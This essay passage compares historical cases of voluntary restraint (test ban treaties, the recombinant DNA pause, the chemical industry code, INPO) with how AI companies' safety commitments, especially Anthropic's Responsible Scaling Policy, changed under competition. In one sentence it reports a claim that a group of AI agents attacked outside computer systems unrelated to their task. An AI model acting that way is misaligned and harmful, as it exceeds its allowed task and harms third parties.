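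The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty has lasted for more than sixty years, and over a hundred countries have joined it. France and China did not join, and they kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

The treaty lasted partly because the signatories gave up little. They could still test underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the arms race between the superpowers but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive. Both sides also treated their remaining obligations somewhat loosely. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) describe American and Soviet underground tests that leaked radioactive gas across borders. Each government could have accused the other of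 a breach, but both kept quiet in public, which protected the treaty but did not protect the people downwind.

### Recombinant DNA and gene-edited babies

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a human gut bacterium. He postponed the experiment when colleagues objected in 1971. In July 1974 he and ten others, including the inventors of the most powerful technique, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the risks. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

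The short pause ended in February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced it with precautions that increased with the risk of the experiment. The next year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made these precautions mandatory for everyone it funded. Scientists who broke the rules could lose grants, as Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, did after he gave genetically altered cells to two patients abroad in 1980 without approval at home. The NIH relaxed the rules from the late 1970s as experience failed to confirm the early fears.

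Nobody lost much ground while everyone was pausing. The rules began to hold some laboratories back more than others once they were competing to produce human insulin in bacteria, which had commercial value. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier before the NIH had approved it, and the scientists said they destroyed the results and started again. A Harvard team needed the highest level of containment to work with the human gene, so it took its experiment to a British military laboratory, where the attempt failed. The young company Genentech built the gene chemically, a method the rules largely did not restrict, and in 1978 it became the first to produce human insulin in bacteria.

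Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits Asilomar with keeping research from getting ahead of the understanding of risk, but argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back the way scientific ones can. The insulin race fits this argument only loosely, because university scientists broke a rule while the company won by a route the rules allowed. Restraint may instead have come easily in 1974 because the pause was brief and the experiments it covered weren't yet worth much money.

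In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had declared that it would be irresponsible to do this before the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed, but their statement was not binding. Chinese guidelines forbade the experiment but set out no clear penalty, and He had hidden it from most of the people who might have stopped him.

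By 2018 many laboratories could edit an embryo. Suppose there were 1,000, and each had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent. Even a very strong norm can therefore fail once, and one failure is enough if the harm is irreversible, as it is for children born from edited embryos.

But He Jiankui's breach did not start a race. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made such work a crime. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he also wanted to edit embryos, but Russia's health ministry called it premature and he did not go ahead. Scientists who held back lost nothing that mattered, because He had gained neither a market nor admiration. Joliot's 1939 paper, by contrast, gave every other laboratory a reason to publish.

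### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry. In the United States, the share of people with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Nash, who has studied trade associations, finds that they impose environmental codes on their members only in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. The American chemical manufacturers' association adopted such a code, Responsible Care, in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

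King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe an industry association's code with more than 100 management practices and hardly any enforcement. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies had to reduce waste but could choose how much, so a scheme to save office paper might qualify. They graded their own progress each year. The association had never expelled a company for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other.

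Polluting companies may join such a code to look clean, which economists call adverse selection. Companies that have joined may stop trying because membership already protects them from criticism (moral hazard). *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds the problem of free riding, since a company that stays out still benefits if the industry's reputation improves.

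King and Lenox tested this with the emissions that 3,606 American plants had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a fairly harmless alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type. Companies that were dirtier than expected were more likely to be members.

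Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so King and Lenox are more confident that the code didn't help than that it did harm. After 1990 the rest of the industry improved faster than before, while members kept their old pace. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier by comparison.

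Later estimates from a larger database, covering 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, are less favourable. They correct for companies choosing whether to join, for example by using whether a company belonged to the trade association before the code existed. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of that decline.

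The same programme seems to have reduced accidents at plants. One estimation method gives 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction, and another gives only 0.66 fewer. A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks a company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on strangers. If so, the code worked where members had their own reasons to follow it.

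From 2005 the association required outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) looked at 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents. The auditors check whether a company has a proper management system but do not limit its emissions, so a company can pass the audit and pollute as much as before.

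The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that the trade association's members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, so we can't tell from the reduction whether the Responsible Care code made any difference.

After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined self-regulation in other industries. It cited research suggesting that executives of leading chemical companies press laggards to follow their industry's code. It also described two voluntary schemes that had failed badly. In 2004 American regulators let large investment banks assess their own risks. Four years later, during a financial crisis, the regulators' chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed". Electricity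 companies wrote their own plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the government stepped back from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

### The nuclear operators' club

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By December, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. They believed that one more accident anywhere could end the whole industry, which is why Rees titled the best-known book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

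INPO had 26 member companies with 66 sites when the oil spill commission studied it. A team of about 20 people, some of them borrowed from other companies, spent two weeks at each site every two years. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out everyone's grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain himself on the spot.

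Companies with poor grades risked more than embarrassment. Their joint insurer could see the grades and charged less for sites that did well. Any company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and none ever tried. INPO also reported serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which could close a plant. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes a procedure for stubborn members that starts with a talk between chief executives, moves to the company's board and ends in suspension. INPO had never had to suspend anyone. These arrangements closely resemble those Ostrom found in lasting commons.

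From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, so it sent more inspectors and letters, and its concerns led the NRC to shut the plant down. INPO convened a panel of industry figures, which condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, but they might well have kept them if INPO had had only its letters to rely on.

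Nuclear plants became safer and more productive. In the early 1980s a typical plant ran at 63 per cent of its capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, according to INPO, the median was above 91 per cent and most plants had no such shutdowns. Accident rates among staff had fallen to a seventh of their earlier level. Nobody can say how much of this was due to INPO, because every operator belonged to it and there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules over the same period.

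INPO also had an easier task than most self-regulators. A sudden shutdown is expensive (one INPO executive puts the cost of even a simple one at about $10 million), so safer operation often paid for itself. When INPO began, government regulation also limited how much the power companies could compete with each other. King and Lenox regard this as one reason INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not. INPO says that cooperation survived when companies later began competing to sell electricity, which suggests weak competition wasn't essential.

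The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has also had failures. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel, although INPO had been evaluating the plant for years. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists have questioned whether an inspector funded by the industry can be impartial. The public can't judge this because INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential.

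A more fundamental test began recently. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors has joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others say they may join later. Aalo Atomics, for example, first wants to see what the NRC will demand. Most of these start-ups have never built a reactor, so they haven't seen what INPO did for the older companies and don't share those companies' memory of Three Mile Island.

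The NRC is meanwhile cutting back. POWER's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026) quotes the head of the industry's lobby group, who expects routine federal inspections to fall by 40 per cent. The NRC's chair has defended such reductions by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That culture developed under a powerful regulator, and nobody knows how well it would last under a weaker one. But insurers still use INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

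### What went with lasting restraint

The table splits three cases into two parts each, either because the second attempt at restraint went differently from the first or because circumstances had changed.

| Case | Actors | Is cheating visible? | Gain from cheating | Sanction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | A few laboratories | Yes, but too late | Large | None | Failed within weeks |
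| Fission papers, 1940 | American physicists | Yes | Smaller, as authors kept credit | Editors withhold papers | Lasted until official secrecy |
| Biological weapons | Two superpowers | Hardly | Small, in American eyes | None | One side cheated, the other held back anyway |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Three states | Yes, but not preparations | Considerable | Others resume | Collapsed after 34 months |
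| Test treaty, 1963 | The same three, then many | Yes | Small | Others resume | Still in force |
| Recombinant DNA | Many laboratories | Mostly | Small at first | Loss of grants, from 1976 | Lasted until rules eased |
| Gene-edited babies | Very many laboratories | Often only afterwards | Small | Unclear at first, then prison | One known offender |
| Responsible Care | 130 to 160 companies | Poorly | Moderate | Expulsion, never used | No gain on pollution |
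| INPO | 26 companies in 2010 | Yes, to inspectors | Moderate | Insurance, closure | Has lasted since 1979 |

The two nuclear testing agreements make the cleanest comparison. The same three governments took part, they could detect each other's atmospheric tests equally well, and no court could punish any of them. What differed most was how much a government could gain by breaking its word. In 1961 a cheat got new weapons data that its rivals lacked. After 1963 anyone could get most of the same data legally by testing underground. (The missile crisis had also frightened the leaders, so this isn't a perfect comparison either.)

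Seeing a breach helps only if the others can still do something about it. Seeing the breach did not save the moratorium, and it would not have saved Szilard's plan. By the time everyone could see Joliot's paper, they had also read the results that the plan was meant to keep secret.

Responsible Care and INPO both began after a disaster, protected a shared reputation, and relied on executives shaming each other. INPO also had its own inspectors, an insurer and a regulator, as well as far fewer members, who competed less and often saved money by being safe. King and Lenox come close to attributing the programs' different results entirely to the inspectors, insurer and regulator when they suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from informed outsiders. But the results of outside certification in the chemical industry suggest that inspectors alone are not enough.

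Where restraint lasted, either cheating offered little advantage or someone outside the group could penalize it. The 1974 pause comes closest to restraint that succeeded through conscience alone, but it had to last only seven months. None of the cases involved people forgoing a large advantage for years without enforcement.

This pattern comes from a handful of famous cases and does not prove a general law. If each of the four features in the table is either high or low, they can combine in 16 ways, and the nine rows cover only about half of them, mostly once each. It is also easier to call a gain "small" once we know that nobody pursued it. And the selection leaves out restraint that worked so well that it left no historical record, such as when someone thought of a weapon and chose to tell nobody.

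## How have AI companies' safety promises changed under competition?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to pause if its safeguards lagged behind its models. This promise was harder to keep than most of the restraint in the earlier cases, because pausing might lose the company its place in the race and nobody could enforce the promise. By the spring of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all made at least part of their promises depend on how careful their rivals were.

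### How the pause would work

The policy consisted of if-then rules. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic could not continue until it had a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely blank, because it couldn't yet tell what models several generations away would require.

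When Anthropic made the promise, it already suspected that it could not reach the highest safety levels alone. One company might stop amateurs from misusing its models, but probably not the intelligence service of a large state. Anthropic hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time models were capable enough to require those levels, so keeping the promise depended partly on political action.

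A footnote in the 2023 text also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", according to GovAI, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0, of October 2024, greatly widened this exception. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would press the US government to regulate.

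### Early revisions

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it also listed four ways it had fallen short of the first version. It had finished a round of tests three days late. It had changed a test of how well models work on their own but hadn't updated the policy to match. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. And in one area the tests weren't designed to show the safety margin the policy required, equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk.

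In three of the four cases, the company dealt with the gap between promise and practice at least partly by changing the promise. It extended the time between rounds of tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed safety margin. It also stopped naming its tests in advance and would instead make a case that a model was still far from the threshold. The reasons were technical and believable. The three-month deadline had pushed staff to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, and nobody knew how to measure a sixfold margin with confidence.

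The timing of a later revision looks worse. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time. It explained that the main danger at this level came from many users getting round the filters, not from an employee stealing the model. That may well be right, but Anthropic's ability to revise its own standard made the standard easier to meet.

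### What version 3.0 removed

Until February 2026, Anthropic presented its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a public promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped that language and the sequence of future safety levels.

Version 3.0 replaces them with two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second sets out what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, including security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves, a standard that RAND calls Security Level 4. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list on its own.

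GovAI points out that the new policy reverses Anthropic's starting position. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were careless. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. Both policies could lead to the same conduct, but Anthropic no longer has to justify doing less, because it is now up to others to persuade it to do more.

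The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable, and the company publicly grades its progress toward them. The Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months, assess the dangers of its models, including some it uses only internally. In these reports, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

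If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to get governments to act. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive.

In its revised safety policy, Anthropic promises a delay in a few stated situations and leaves every other case to its own judgement. In those other cases it could still pause while a rival moved ahead, but it hasn't promised to. Some press accounts were blunter. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one, but the policy contains no such rule.

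Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with cyber operations, which it had been assessing as a possible addition. These two deletions got less attention, and Anthropic didn't explain either. Seven months later, its chief executive named a cyberattack by AI agents as one of his two main reasons for wanting the industry to slow down.

### Anthropic's reasons

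Anthropic's first reason was that it had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed its thresholds. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that someone could use a model to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

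This mattered because Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would alarm other companies and governments, and a company is less likely to alarm them if it is unsure whether it has crossed the threshold.

Its second reason was that governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress in Washington. The third was that no single company could achieve some of the safeguards alone. RAND's report on protecting model weights describes a still higher standard, Security Level 5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

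GovAI adds a fourth reason, that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would force it into enormous expense or a pause. A decision from 10 February 2026 shows how this might work. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it liked. Had the model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish a detailed case that it had the risks of misalignment under control. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy abolished the threshold. Outsiders had little way to check the finding, though none of this shows that it was wrong.

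Blurry thresholds are a good reason to replace fixed tests with fuller reports, but a weaker reason to drop the pause, because Anthropic had already handled doubt another way. In May 2025, it could not tell whether its new model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

The third reason is that the safeguards may be impossible to build. But a promise to pause if safeguards aren't ready has an effect only when they aren't ready, so this seems to be the situation the promise was for. It is a reason to continue only if others will continue regardless, so it depends on the collective action problem. Anthropic itself says that the situation it fears, a lone pause while others race on, "has not yet arisen". This also means it may not have been entitled to use the exception in version 2.0, which required a rival to have passed, or be about to pass, a threshold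 without equivalent safeguards.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that Anthropic went back on a safety promise people had relied on. He gives the company credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, but he thinks the reversal makes future coordination harder, both among companies and between companies and governments.

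One critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company in advance, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. They had presented it as a firm commitment he could hold the company to, unlike its vaguer assurances about not speeding up the field. Another critic said people had chosen careers partly because of the RSP. These critics asked why Anthropic hadn't written down that it would pause only if others did, if that had been its intention all along.

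More generally, they argue that a commitment is valuable in the cases where the company would rather not keep it, and a company that can rewrite its policy whenever it likes has not given up anything in those cases. If that is how Anthropic treated the RSP, outsiders should also discount its roadmaps, and perhaps other companies' promises. Mowshowitz therefore reads version 3.0 as a plan of action and sees nothing in it that is likely to bind the company.

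Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and joined Anthropic only in 2025, agrees with part of this. He wishes the original had not so strongly suggested a unilateral commitment. But he helped devise such policies in 2023 and maintains that a voluntary pause was never one of their main goals. The policies were supposed to make companies work harder on safeguards, give regulators something to copy and build agreement about the risks. The early proposals even recommended escape clauses. Karnofsky also said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

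Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well when its targets were hard but reachable. To meet the ASL-3 standard, many departments with other priorities had to cooperate on filters, exemptions for trusted customers and complaints about wrongly blocked requests. He believes they wouldn't have achieved the same protection without the RSP. But Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would cross the thresholds for the next levels within two years, and he saw no way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years.

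He can imagine circumstances that would justify a unilateral pause, but he doubts that anyone can describe them well enough in advance to make a binding commitment. He expects that a company that stopped in the current climate would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would prefer joint restraint to a race, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see another's pause purely as an opportunity.

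Both sides are right, but about different years. The 2023 text was close to unconditional, since an exception for imminent global catastrophe hardly weakens a promise. After October 2024 the text was openly conditional on rivals' actions, but the condition appeared where few people looked, and GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the commitment was binding. Karnofsky's account of what he and his colleagues intended is probably accurate too, but it doesn't settle what Anthropic owed to people who heard something else from its staff.

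In GovAI's assessment, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund say they disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep it but use the escape clause, or openly drop it and offer something else. They thought the third was best. Using the escape clause would tempt Anthropic to understate how much danger it was adding, and they had never considered a real pause likely. Still, they expect that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public pledge would have caused an outcry that a candid Risk Report will not.

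They also thought that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals. That criticism is hard to answer, because rivals' behaviour may explain why a company won't promise to stop, but not why it can't promise to employ a certain number of safety researchers.

### From version 3.1 to the November delay

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next four and a half months. Version 3.1 made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside reviews. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological weapons. In February, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" a team make something far worse than Covid-19. Since May, the model must be able to substitute for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, which is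 harder, but the weapon need only be about as bad as Covid-19, which is easier.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, changed the threshold for automated AI research for the second time. The threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it down by as much. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define. Crossing it would not oblige the company to pause unless it also had a clear lead or all its close rivals had strong safeguards. The clearest new duty would be an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. Anthropic also narrowed access to unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

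The publications have at least appeared. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case in numbered claims, such as that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and includes Claude's own review of the argument. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the evaluation group METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding ways around the company's biological weapons filters. The goal Anthropic set itself was for the system to match everything that hundreds of outside participants find through the company's reward scheme. By its own assessment, it met that goal in October, almost three months early.

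Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive had changed his mind about how fast AI should be developed. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

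On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company first wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company was also pausing the general release of new advanced models.

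Nine months after it withdrew its promise to hold back training until its safeguards were good enough, Anthropic voluntarily held back training for that reason for a short time. It has not restored the promise. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and considers self-regulation insufficient because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone.

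### Clauses that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It can do so only if it has confirmed what happened, announces the change, finds that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stays more protective than the rival.

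Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is looser. In it, the company recommends some safeguards to the whole industry because they do little good unless everyone adopts them, and warns that its own adoption may depend on whether others follow. Meta used a similar idea to define danger. Its framework, also from February 2025, tests whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe, and a model can hardly do that if a rival has already released one with the same abilities.

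| Policy | When the company may do less | What it has to do then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless rival is about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to | Press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others don't adopt similar safeguards | Nothing specific |
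| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm it, announce the change, add little risk and stay safer than the rival |
| Anthropic, 2026 | By default, for the strongest safeguards | Publish its reasoning, with board approval if it relies heavily on comparisons with rivals |

OpenAI's conditions are the strictest of the recent ones, but they still allow the least careful company to lower everyone else's standards. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, and four companies were at 80 when a fifth released a dangerous model at 40. If all four had OpenAI's clause, each could cut its score almost in half, to 41, and still be safer than the fifth. The clause would still help by stopping the four from undercutting each other any further.

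The requirement to add little risk is supposed to prevent this, but it works less well when several companies use it. If one of five companies has created a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and each of the other four would add one percentage point by relaxing its safeguards, each can call its own share small even though together they add four points.

### Google and weapons

Google's promise about weapons had no such clause. In 2018 about 4,000 employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that listed things it would not build, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and technologies for surveillance that violates international norms.

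On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Its current principles promise appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but they do not rule out weapons. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security.

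Competition had also changed the market, as Google's main rivals no longer avoided defence work. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024. By the end of that year, Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic had begun supplying those agencies through the software company Palantir.

Google's pledge not to build weapons was a different kind of restraint from a pause. Refusing to build weapons loses a company customers but hardly slows its research, so Google could have kept the pledge without falling behind in the race to build the most capable models. Keeping it would have risked revenue and influence in Washington, where a new administration had taken office two weeks earlier. The pledge had lasted more than six and a half years, and for most of that time there was little money in military uses of the kind of AI that Google now sells.

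### Keeping the promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for instance, to test models before release, protect unreleased weights from theft and publish reports on what their models could do. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on their public disclosures, using specific criteria drawn from the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was slightly above half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven scored zero.

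That last figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. A company has its own reasons to protect its most valuable property from theft, and to keep its methods secret from thieves. Scores based on disclosure can't distinguish a company that does nothing from one that doesn't disclose what it does. The commitments that mentioned particular models also covered only those more powerful than the best of mid-2023, and several signatories never built any. So the study shows that the public often can't tell whether companies kept their promises, which is a weakness when public opinion is the only means of enforcement, but it doesn't show that companies broke them half the time.

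Google and OpenAI had both promised safety reports for significant new models, but had left themselves to decide which models those were. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation for the model about three weeks later, explaining that the early version was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

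Companies made more demanding commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to twenty. Each promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

By March 2026, twelve companies had published such a framework, according to GovAI, so at least eight signatories had not. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed in Seoul as Zhipu, its name then, still had none when the Future of Life Institute graded them that summer. xAI published a draft in time but missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version, which it finished in August.

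A company can also have a safety framework that is weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared twelve frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. In the Seoul text, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all promised not to build a model whose risks they couldn't contain. Read strictly, the text makes no exception for cases where rivals are careless, yet all three companies have since published policies under which they might build such a model.

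### How much of this is competition?

The companies themselves mention competition often, but it is a convenient thing to blame. It makes a retreat look forced.

In 2024, Anthropic gave up tests and margins that it didn't know how to apply, and immature measurement explains those changes well. It doesn't explain the change to Google's weapons pledge, because a company can recognise a weapon without better science.

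Politics affects companies' safety promises through both competition and direct government pressure. Without a law that binds every company, a careful one has to worry about careless competitors. Direct pressure came on the day Anthropic published version 3.0, when the defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use. The threats included the loss of Pentagon contracts, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. This pressure does not seem to explain the revision, which had been in preparation for much longer than a day. The military limits were in a different policy, and Anthropic refused to give them up.

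The law may have encouraged companies to promise less. California can now fine large developers that don't follow their own published safety frameworks, so a bold promise carries a legal risk that it didn't when nobody could enforce it. Anthropic keeps a separate document for these legal duties, and Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has criticised that document as weaker than the RSP, with no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. It is unknown whether fear of enforcement also influenced the RSP.

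Commercial interest is the hardest explanation to separate from competition. Investors valued Anthropic at about $380 billion when it dropped the pause, and in November it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record. Its leaders are rich because the company grew quickly, and Karnofsky is married to its president. Even a company with no rivals would lose money by pausing. To distinguish the two motives, we would have to see what a developer does when it is far ahead, but the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

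The November delay is the best evidence so far of how competition affects these promises. Anthropic waited even though its rivals were as close as ever and no law or agreement required it to, so competition had evidently not made slowing down impossible. It seems instead to have made Anthropic unwilling to say in advance when it would have to slow down, which is a weaker claim than the one the company made in February. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The 2023 policy made much the same promise, but with thresholds and tests that outsiders could hold the company to.

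## What has restraint cost AI companies, and what has it gained them?

In the week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused to lift two limits on the American military's use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. No AI company has been penalized more visibly for restraint, although the penalty came from a customer and had little to do with a rival getting ahead.

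### The Pentagon dispute

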